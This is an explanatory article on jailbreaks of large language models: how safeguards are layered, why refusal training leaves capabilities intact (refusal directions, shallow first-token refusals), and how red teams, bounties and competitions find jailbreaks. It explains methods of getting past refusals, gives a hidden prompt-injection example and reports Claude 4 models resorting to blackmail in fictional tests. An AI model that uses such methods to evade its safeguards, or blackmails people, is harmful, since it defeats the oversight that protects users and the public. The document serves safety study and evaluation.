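# Jailbreaks that unlock dangerous capabilities: how they are found, disclosed and patched, and why narrow fixes may not hold

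## What a jailbreak gets past: capabilities, refusals and layers of safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an artificial intelligence (AI) model that gets past its safeguards. The term applies mostly to large language models, the systems behind assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These models generate text and program code and, when a developer connects them to the right tools, carry out long tasks on a computer. Developers train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help making weapons or breaking into networks, and usually run filters around them as well. A jailbreak gives the user access to capabilities the model already has.

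A capability is something a model can do when nothing stops it, whether or not it does so when asked. A refusal is a trained response in which the model declines a request it may be able to fulfil. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse of a capability, such as refusal training, automated filters, account monitoring or limits on who gets access.

Developers measure capability and refusal separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a technical document released with the models on June 9, 2026, reports both. Testers did much of their work on chemistry and biology capabilities with a "helpful-only" version of the model, from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards against harmful answers. To measure refusals, Anthropic sent the model single-message harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model gave a harmless response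 to 97.09% of them without filters and 96.94% with filters, a difference within the margin of error. The filters therefore made no measurable difference on these requests, and the refusals came from the model's own training. Because each request was a single message, the test doesn't show how the model responds when someone keeps trying.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks, uplift and dual use

Suppose an online bookshop trains its assistant never to give away the ending of a detective novel. The novels are in the assistant's training data, so it is capable of revealing their endings, but it refuses to. A customer who finds a wording that makes it name the murderer has jailbroken it. If the wording works for only one novel, it is a narrow jailbreak, a technique that unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of prohibited requests. In this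 example, it would work for every novel and for the other things the shop has told its assistant not to discuss.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction for computer attacks. A "task-specific" jailbreak gets the model to complete one task, while a universal one unblocks most or all such tasks. The company considers universal jailbreaks more worrying because an attacker who has one does not need to find a new one for each task. Many real techniques fall between the two, unblocking several behaviours but failing on others.

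How much a jailbreak matters also depends on uplift, which is how much more a tool lets a person do than they already could by other available means. A customer who gets the bookshop's assistant to reveal a novel's ending gains almost nothing if the ending is on a fan site, but a good deal if the novel is out of print and nobody has ever discussed it online.

Anthropic's testing of Mythos 5 included a benign exercise in which six teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Each team had a PhD-level biologist and a person skilled in using language models. Three of the six biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the same plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Because there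 were only six teams and all of them had the model, the exercise is better evidence that the model can make up for missing expertise than of how much it helped.

The same exercise shows that developers cannot simply treat such knowledge as dangerous, because much of it is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced models, gives the example of training data about pathogens, which lets a model assist with vaccine development but could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. According to the report, removing all such material from the training data would severely degrade the model's usefulness in science, medicine and security.

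Computer security has the same difficulty, since people must find a flaw before they can either repair or exploit it. Anthropic allows its later model Claude Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, the human-readable text that programmers write. It still blocks the model from looking for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form, because it associates that work more with attackers. This rule will also block some defenders who need to examine compiled programs.

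### One request through a guarded service

Suppose one of those defenders is a hospital system administrator who depends on an old program whose source code is lost. The administrator asks an AI assistant to check the compiled version for security flaws. The request is legitimate, but its wording doesn't prove that.

On a typical guarded service, the message first goes to an input classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests it judges harmful. If it blocks the administrator's harmless request, that is a false positive. If it lets the message through, the main model, which has been trained to refuse harmful requests, may decline, answer in part or answer in full. An output classifier then checks the answer, which helps when a request looked innocent but the reply does not. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers using such measures as complementary layers, so that no single one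 has to catch everything. A jailbreak has to get past every layer that would otherwise have stopped the harmful answer.

Real services do not always follow this order. On Fable 5, Anthropic screens for harmful cyber use in two stages. First, a probe checks all traffic. A probe is a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. When the probe flags something, a separate language model examines the conversation, and Anthropic uses both results to decide whether to block it.

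Safeguards may not block a task until the model is well into it. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get towards a working attack on the software engine inside the Chrome browser. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. This high rate is evidence of broad coverage but little evidence of resistance to jailbreaks, because Anthropic did not try to evade the safeguards in its cyber evaluations of Fable 5.

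The administrator gets a different response to a blocked request depending on how they reached the model. Anthropic's own apps automatically send the request to a less capable model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user of the switch. Businesses that connect their software directly to Fable 5 get a refusal that states its category by default, but they can choose automatic fallback instead. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback. The company acknowledged that it had set the filters cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

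The last layer works after the conversation has ended. With the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of all traffic on models of that class, partly to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. A filter that examines one conversation at a time could easily miss a spread-out attack. OpenAI reports that its automated systems look for signs of misuse in content and behaviour, and that it assesses the accounts and conversations they flag and can revoke access. For businesses that build products on its models, OpenAI can block an individual end user whose biology or chemistry activity looks risky, and the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. These measures can act on a jailbreak that every earlier layer missed, but by then the user may already have the answer.

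### One model, two products

Anthropic's June 2026 release separates the model from its safeguards unusually clearly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and went on sale at the same price. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with the classifiers described above. It offered Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in a programme called Project Glasswing. It also planned a version for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still in place. So the same model can appear with different combinations of safeguards, depending on who is using it. (Anthropic suspended access to both products later that month and afterwards restored it.)

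Mythos 5 still has its refusal training, but restricting access to vetted users takes the place of the classifier. The hospital administrator might get help from Mythos 5 that is unavailable from Fable 5, but only after persuading Anthropic of who they are and what they need it for.

The fallback protects only to the extent that the substitute model is weaker at the task. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives from Fable 5. The test results in Anthropic's system card, all from runs with safeguards off, are less absolute.

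| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduce a known software flaw from a short description, one attempt | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| ExploitBench: average number of stages reached towards a working attack, out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| Firefox 147: turn known crashes in the browser's code engine into a working attack | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The two models perform similarly at reproducing known flaws but differ widely in turning a flaw into something an attacker could use. That second ability is most of what the classifiers on Fable 5 block. Because the classifiers fired consistently across the cyber tests, Anthropic judged that Fable 5 gave no uplift over Opus 4.8 on such tasks. That judgement depends on the classifiers continuing to work, since a user who got past them would have access to some or all of the ability of the model in the left-hand column.

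Anthropic kept the arrangement for the next version, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with somewhat narrower blocking.

### Two problems that are not jailbreaks

Reports about AI security often mention jailbreaks alongside prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. For example, a traveller might ask an assistant to compare hotels, and one hotel's web page might contain invisible instructions for any AI reading it to rank that hotel first. The traveller is the victim. In a jailbreak, the user is trying to get around the rules, and the possible victims are usually people outside the conversation. Anthropic's system card covers jailbreak tests of the cyber safeguards in one chapter and prompt injection in another.

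Getting a model to reveal its system prompt is a separate case. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a business places before every conversation, such as what tone the bookshop's assistant should take and which titles it should recommend. A customer who extracts that text has learned something the shop may have preferred to keep private, but has not unlocked any dangerous capability, and the assistant may still refuse to name the murderer.

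### What can lie behind the safeguards

Evaluators who want to know what a model can do often switch off its filters. According to its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models under deliberately permissive conditions to learn before release whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks.

In December 2026 that method produced a clear difference between OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, which simulates a company network for practising attacks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute had not planted a route for the models to find, and the network's design had gone through threat modelling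 and a security review, according to the accompanying paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Capabilities changed quickly. The AI Security Institute reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range, a small and weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In June, no model the institute had tested could complete a similar range with basic defences added.

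Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. It also notes that no security team was watching the network, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that a real company with alert defenders would be a harder target.

The model also ran without its cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public can do with it. A jailbreak that obtains one forbidden answer would not necessarily reproduce the result, because an attack lasting hours involves a long series of actions and the safeguards could interrupt any of them. The test does show how large a capability the safeguards have to contain. It agrees with OpenAI's own assessment in *Path to Astra*, which placed Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Astra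 was the first OpenAI model to get that designation, and the company said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections.

When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer usually responds with a patch, a change to the model or its surrounding filters. The patch may stop the reported technique from working, but it normally leaves the capability in the model, available to anyone who finds another way to reach it. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make the remaining ones take enough time and resources that it can detect them before anybody uses them at scale. Whether patches can achieve even that is an empirical question. It leads to the central question about jailbreaks, which is what repairing a refusal achieves if the capability remains.

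## Why refusal training leaves the capability in place

A language model acquires most of its knowledge before anyone teaches it to refuse. In the first stage, pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Predicting a chemistry textbook well takes some grasp of chemistry, so the model picks up knowledge whether or not the developer would want it to share that knowledge. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or decline them. In the second stage, post-training, developers show the model examples of good responses and reward the responses they prefer, including refusals of harmful requests.

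Post-training can also add skills, but the part that teaches refusal acts on the model's responses. The model is rewarded for declining, and it can decline while keeping everything it would need to answer, so deleting the knowledge takes other methods.

Comparisons of models before and after post-training fit this account. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that post-training did not change where models store factual knowledge, although it adapted some of that knowledge and added more. However, the internal pattern associated with refusal differed between the two versions.

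Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, tested this more directly by teaching models to refuse harmless subjects. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (trained it further on a small, specialised dataset) until it declined 95.5% of grade-school maths questions. A second round of fine-tuning got it answering again with most of its accuracy intact, though that round used worked questions and answers, so it may have retaught a little maths. When the refusals came only from a standing instruction, cancelling the instruction fully restored the model's performance.

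### Competing objectives and gaps in coverage

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *Jailbroken* that safety training fails for two reasons, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Much of the later research builds on this explanation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but some prompts make them conflict. If refusing would mean ignoring an instruction or producing very unlikely text, the model may comply. The conflict is partly built into the training. OpenAI's training formula for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, rewarded preferred answers but penalised the model for drifting from the base model or getting worse at predicting ordinary text. Such penalties help a model keep its general abilities, so the training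 that teaches refusals also helps preserve the capabilities those refusals are meant to block.

Mismatched generalization occurs when a model can understand requests that its safety training didn't cover. Pretraining uses far more varied text than safety training does, so there are many such requests. Suppose the bookshop from the previous section trained its assistant to refuse using only examples of customers asking how a novel ends. The assistant might still give the ending away to a teacher who wants help marking an essay, because it knows the ending and understands the task, but its refusal training included nothing similar.

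Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests drawn from the companies' own red-teaming (authorised attempts by people or programs to defeat a system's safeguards). Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests and Claude with none. But for each of the 32, at least one jailbreak in the study worked on each model. On a further 317 requests, three techniques were enough to get GPT-4 to comply with 96% and Claude with 99%.

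The Claude results include an early example of a narrow fix. Evidence suggested that Anthropic had trained the model specifically to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play jailbreak in the study failed on it, but other techniques still worked. Claude also refused a harmless control question when it was framed as role play, so the training had produced false positives too.

Some jailbreaks worked on GPT-4 but not on the older, less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, because they used unusual formats that only GPT-4 could understand. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not solve either problem by themselves, because each new ability adds to what safety training has to cover. These models are long out of date, so the jailbreaks' success rates are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers had no access to the companies' training data, so they could confirm their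 explanation only indirectly.

Training a model to refuse one request also makes it likelier to refuse others that it processes in a similar way, according to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026). Harmless requests that merely look harmful are very similar to harmful ones, so the model starts refusing them too. In the early and middle phases of training, the model refused even ordinary requests about 10% of the time. By the same logic, refusal training would give little protection against a harmful request that looks nothing like the training examples.

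Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its own training. When it trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all its examples for avoiding harm were conversations without tools. The models then behaved badly in fictional tests where they could act through tools, sometimes resorting to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to training that covered too few kinds of situation, and suggests that a model in unfamiliar situations falls back on habits from pretraining. Adding descriptions of tools to the training scenarios made the bad behaviour substantially rarer, even when the tools were no use for the task. These tests measured what a model does on its own initiative, not how it responds to jailbreaks, so they support the explanation only by analogy.

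### A single internal direction

Wei and colleagues could observe only a model's inputs and outputs. With openly downloadable models, researchers can also examine the activations, which are the numbers a model computes in between. A "direction" in these activations is a pattern across many of the numbers that can be strongly or weakly present at any moment.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction that separated harmful requests from harmless ones and controlled refusal. When they suppressed that direction, the models mostly stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful instructions. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, a version of Google's Gemma declined to list the health benefits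 of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The models' other abilities hardly changed. With its refusal direction removed, Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test, against 79.9% before, and 90.8% on grade-school maths, against 91.2%. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the five models in the paper's main results. Many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

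General tests don't show whether the same is true of dangerous knowledge. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested two small open models on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Removing the refusal direction left the probability of a correct answer essentially unchanged, but made the models less likely to refuse open-ended questions.

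If refusal depends on one signal, then retraining a model to decline another kind of request may do little more than teach it to switch the signal on in one more situation. Someone who has the model's weights can still suppress the signal. People who use a model through an app can't reach its internals, but Arditi and colleagues examined one prompt-based jailbreak on one small model and found that the refusal signal was much weaker. That suggests a prompt can have a similar effect, though a single example can't show how often. They also warned that their findings might not extend to larger proprietary models, and that the signal might represent something like "danger" instead of refusal.

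Two later studies, both summarised in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, complicate this picture. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. A probe like the one on Fable 5 might therefore detect the harm even when refusal has failed.

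*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of requests that models decline for different reasons, and found distinct directions for them. However, strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for clarification.

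### The first words of an answer

Refusals also tend to depend on the first few words of the response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared base and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. On 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained models opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I am unable" about 96% of the time. The base models, which had no safety training, gave far fewer harmful answers when their responses were started with a refusal phrase. The most effective phrase cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.

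They then measured, token by token, how far the safety-trained model's predictions differed from the base model's over the course of a harmful answer. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. A simple product shows why this matters:

probability of a harmful answer = probability of a harmful opening × probability of continuing harmfully after that opening

Suppose a model has a 0.9 probability of starting a harmful answer and a 0.9 probability of continuing once it has started, so the probability of a full harmful answer is 0.81. If refusal training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the total falls to 0.0009 and the model passes ordinary safety tests. But if a harmful answer gets started, by whatever means, the model still has a 0.9 probability of continuing it.

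Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how models are trained. People who write example responses don't start a harmful answer and then refuse. When developers instead reward the model's own responses, a model that has already learned to open with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer, so training rarely penalises what would come after such a beginning.

Based on this diagnosis, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, alongside harmless material. When an answer already contained five harmful tokens, the original model went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases and the retrained one in 2.8%. The improvement was smaller against a jailbreak that searches automatically for effective inputs, where the rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The retrained model remained almost as useful on ordinary requests.

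Shallow refusals are also easy to damage by accident. Fine-tuning the original Llama model on harmless dialogue summaries raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With changes to the first few tokens restricted during that fine-tuning, the rate reached only 3.2%. A developer who patches a model and later retrains it for an unrelated purpose could therefore weaken the patch without meaning to.

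More recent work confirms that developers can deepen refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares safety training delivered in stages with a standard method that teaches from pairs of better and worse answers. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total, and the advantage lasted well past the opening of the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models keep an internal assessment of harm far into an answer, and that it becomes clearer as the harmful text accumulates. The shallowness is therefore more in how training affects the model's behaviour than in the model's recognition of harm.

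### Training models to reason about the rules

An ordinary chat model has to either refuse or comply from its first word. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, which gives it more chances to detect a problem. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI used this in its o-series models. OpenAI first trained the models on examples whose reasoning refers to the relevant written safety rules, then rewarded them for using those rules well. It reported that the resulting o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests.

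Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its decision to refuse, using four open reasoning models and 1,946 requests. They generated several chains of thought for each request and several answers from each chain. Answers varied much less within a chain than between chains, so the reasoning influenced whether the model refused. Removing a single direction suppressed refusal less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and it typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Refusal is therefore harder to remove from these models without also reducing their capability.

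Models differ, though, in how far into their reasoning they decide whether to refuse. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model trained with deliberative alignment, the decision formed gradually over the course of the reasoning. In a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output, the first sentence of reasoning often settled the decision, at least on requests the researchers selected because the outcome depended on the reasoning. That looks much like the old problem moved from the start of the answer to the start of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes another failure, in which many poorly aligned reasoning models recognise harm throughout their reasoning but lose the tendency to refuse just before answering.

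*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared training methods on the same three base models. One method trained the model to imitate example answers, another added reasoning about whether each request was safe, and a third, preference training, used pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the share of 2,000 jailbreak prompts that produced a harmful answer, and the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused.

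| Training | Harmful answers: Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B | Harmless prompts refused: Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% | 59.1% | 51.2% | 6.0% | 0.4% | 17.2% |
| Imitation | 47.8% | 44.2% | 35.3% | 59.6% | 36.0% | 62.4% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 45.3% | 38.6% | 36.6% | 42.8% | 0.8% | 24.0% |
| Preference | 21.8% | 3.4% | 18.8% | 34.4% | 31.6% | 32.0% |

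Adding reasoning greatly reduced false positives but helped only a little, or not at all, against these jailbreaks. It helped much more on a second, smaller set of jailbreak prompts, cutting Llama's harmful answers from 34.3% to 6.7%. Preference training was strongest on the larger set but refused about a third of the harmless prompts. The comparison isn't exact because preference training used a somewhat different dataset. Inside the models, reasoning produced a distinct kind of refusal, and in Llama and Qwen the signal built up gradually across the layers instead of peaking in the middle. Nguyen and colleagues found no method that spread refusal widely through the model, preserved its general ability and also allowed small, targeted corrections.

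Reasoning does not remove the coverage problem either. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model handled every explicit harmful request safely. But when they had to infer the harmful purpose from scattered information, 18% of one version's responses and 45% of the other's were unsafe. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) found in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* that a model can learn a stronger model's way of reasoning about safety and still keep unsafe behaviour from its base model.

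Anthropic's experiments suggest that safety training works better when the examples include the right reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like those in their tests, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also explained the values behind the choice, it fell to about 3%. Training the model to advise users on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as training it on a far larger set of test-like examples, and the improvement carried over better to a broader assessment. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about intended behaviour.

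Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a specific jailbreak. They object to using it on a symptom of a wider failure, because it may improve the test score without fixing the failure.

### When a refusal hides little, and when a jailbreak spoils the answer

Some refusals reflect a real limit, so a refusal does not prove that the model could have answered. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals largely disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories, such as those that were too vague or beyond their abilities. Refusals due to inability therefore seem to depend partly on different mechanisms from safety refusals.

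A model may also refuse questions it would have answered wrongly. Before it was trained to refuse, Llama 3.1 8B answered 69.5% of the four-option WMDP biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. If a version of it refused every question, about 30% of those refusals would replace wrong answers. Studies that count how often jailbreaks get past refusals can therefore overstate the danger. Wei and colleagues, for example, counted any on-topic response as a success without grading its accuracy. To find out what a model would have said instead of refusing, evaluators need to compare its refusals with the answers of a version that responds freely, as Anthropic does with its helpful-only versions.

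Even when the knowledge is there, a jailbreak may damage the answer. Nikolić and colleagues named this loss the jailbreak tax and defined it, for questions where the jailbreak gets a response, as

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal score that it loses when jailbroken, so a model that drops from 80% to 60% has a tax of 25%. Across eight types of jailbreak, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, with no clear link to how often the jailbreak got past the refusal. The tax was similar for Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

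That last result has not held for newer models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, from Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, mostly with multiple-choice biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost 33.1% of its performance on average. Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7%, and the most effective technique against Anthropic's classifiers reduced its performance by only about 2%. Weaker models lost more partly because they often failed to understand the disguised question. The two studies used different models and mostly different jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues also took the best result from ten ways of phrasing each question, so their figures show what a skilled and persistent user could get.

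Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that needed more reasoning. The average loss across all the models was 21.8% on a test of difficult science problems and 12.0% on WMDP biology, which mostly tests recall. In a preliminary experiment on a multi-step agentic task, several jailbreaks reduced the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. A clumsy jailbreak may therefore degrade a long cyberattack more than a single factual answer. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to count on jailbreaks causing any meaningful loss of quality when arguing that a model is safe to release.

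## How jailbreaks are found, and what a clean test shows

If a good jailbreak leaves most of a model's ability intact, the protection depends largely on how hard such a jailbreak is to find. Developers estimate this difficulty by having people attack the safeguards, usually before release. A clean test is one in which nobody succeeds, and how much it shows depends on who was searching, what they could see and how long they tried.

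### Who searches, and what they can see

The developer's own red team starts earliest and has the most access. It knows how the safeguards work and can switch off individual layers to see what each one contributes. Programs now do much of the searching, generating attacks and refining the promising ones. For GPT-5.6, a family of models released in July 2026, this automated search took the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

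Developers also hire specialists. Four private red-teaming organisations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on June 3. Many of their testers had worked on earlier releases and already knew OpenAI's rules and safeguards. OpenAI gave them a version of the service that behaved like the public product but also showed the conversation monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels, whereas an ordinary attacker sees only whether an answer arrives. OpenAI reported that it had dealt with all of the organisations' findings before launch.

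Government institutes can get similar access. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) saw the same internal signals for GPT-5.6 and also had the exact wording of the policies that the monitor enforces. It worked with OpenAI in rounds, reporting jailbreaks and then testing the improved system. Testers with this much information can work faster than a real attacker, so a jailbreak they find in a few hours might take an outsider much longer. If they fail to find one, that is more reassuring than if an outsider fails.

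The institute's US counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Most published work calls it CAISI, but *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. DualChem is a benchmark from the company Scale AI that measures whether models help with chemistry questions that could serve either research or harm. The centre's experts helped decide what it should cover. The centre and the AI Security Institute also assessed the cyber capability of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which trailed the leading closed US models, but that assessment did not test the model's safeguards.

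A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws. In April 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of the company's biology safety questions from a new chat without triggering moderation, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). Applicants needed experience in red-teaming, security or biosecurity, and had three months for testing. Only jailbreaks of the model in OpenAI's Codex desktop app counted. If nobody had won, that would have been evidence about five questions in one app, and much weaker evidence about GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT or in other companies' products.

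Public competitions attract more people. The security company Gray Swan has held 19 since September 2024, with more than $1 million in prizes and 8.5 million conversations across 147 models, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It keeps the models anonymous during the contests so participants can't look up a particular product's known weaknesses. The company then uses attacks from the competitions in its benchmarks.

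After a model is released, anyone with an account can search for jailbreaks. Each searcher knows less about the safeguards than an official tester does, but there are far more of them and they have no deadline. Some publish their results. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), done independently after both models' release, found that attacks that adapted to the models' responses did better than fixed ones.

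In the spring of 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as ordinary users. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that they got each service to produce what the GAO described as a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours. They used a bombing scenario for two of the services and an electrical grid scenario for the other two, so the results can't be used to rank the four services. The results do show that people can get past the safeguards on all four that quickly without a developer's cooperation, at least for these two kinds of attack.

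### The share of attempts that succeed

A tester can measure how often attempts get a harmful answer. Gray Swan publishes this rate for 54 models, separately for chemical and biological weapons. An attempt may be a single message or a longer conversation. The company keeps its questions private so that developers can't train models on them. An attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Gray Swan tested in November 2026, has a 1.4% chance of succeeding for chemical weapons and a 2.9% chance for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures are 5.7% and 6.2%.

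In the company's November competition, which covered 24 models and a different set of attacks, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates depend on the participants' skill and on what the organisers asked them to obtain, so they aren't comparable with the benchmark figures.

A low chance per attempt can still mean a high chance overall, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then

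chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%. At the 2.9% rate for biological weapons, it would be about 77%.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the bookshop's assistant gives away a novel's ending in 1.4% of all attempts. That could happen if it had a 14% chance of giving away the ending at each attempt for a tenth of the novels, and no chance for the rest. A customer who tried 50 times to get one particular ending would almost certainly succeed if the novel was in that tenth, and would fail otherwise. The customer's overall chance would therefore be about 10%.

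Other kinds of dependence between attempts can raise or lower the chance of success. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. A developer who monitors accounts may suspend the attacker long before then. The 51% therefore illustrates how quickly small chances add up, but it is a poor forecast of whether a particular attacker would succeed.

The share of successful attempts also depends heavily on which attacks the tester includes, and a developer can get a low figure by testing weak ones. The figure usually counts single answers, so a narrow jailbreak that gets one answer can count as much as a universal one that would have gotten hundreds. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score, because a success rate on harmful requests doesn't measure how many harmless requests the model refuses.

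Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) addresses the last of these problems. The benchmarking company's Safety Index, launched on December 1, combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, giving the first more weight. It draws on four public evaluations and one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques.

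The index also tests each model in the way an attacker would reach it. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, with any filters the developer has added. It runs open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) on its own computers without added filters, since an attacker could do the same. The current version mainly covers harms that almost everyone condemns, and more nuanced harms and more sophisticated attacks are left to later versions. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model distinguishes clearly harmful requests from clearly harmless ones and resists familiar techniques, but weak evidence that it would resist a determined expert.

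### Hours of expert work

UK AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. For the comparisons in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), a jailbreak had to produce answers to prohibited requests that were about as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards. This is stricter than counting successful attempts, because the technique has to work across many requests and the answers have to be accurate.

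By then the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested, but finding one took more effort than before. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. Finding a jailbreak took an expert about 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than 7 hours on the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

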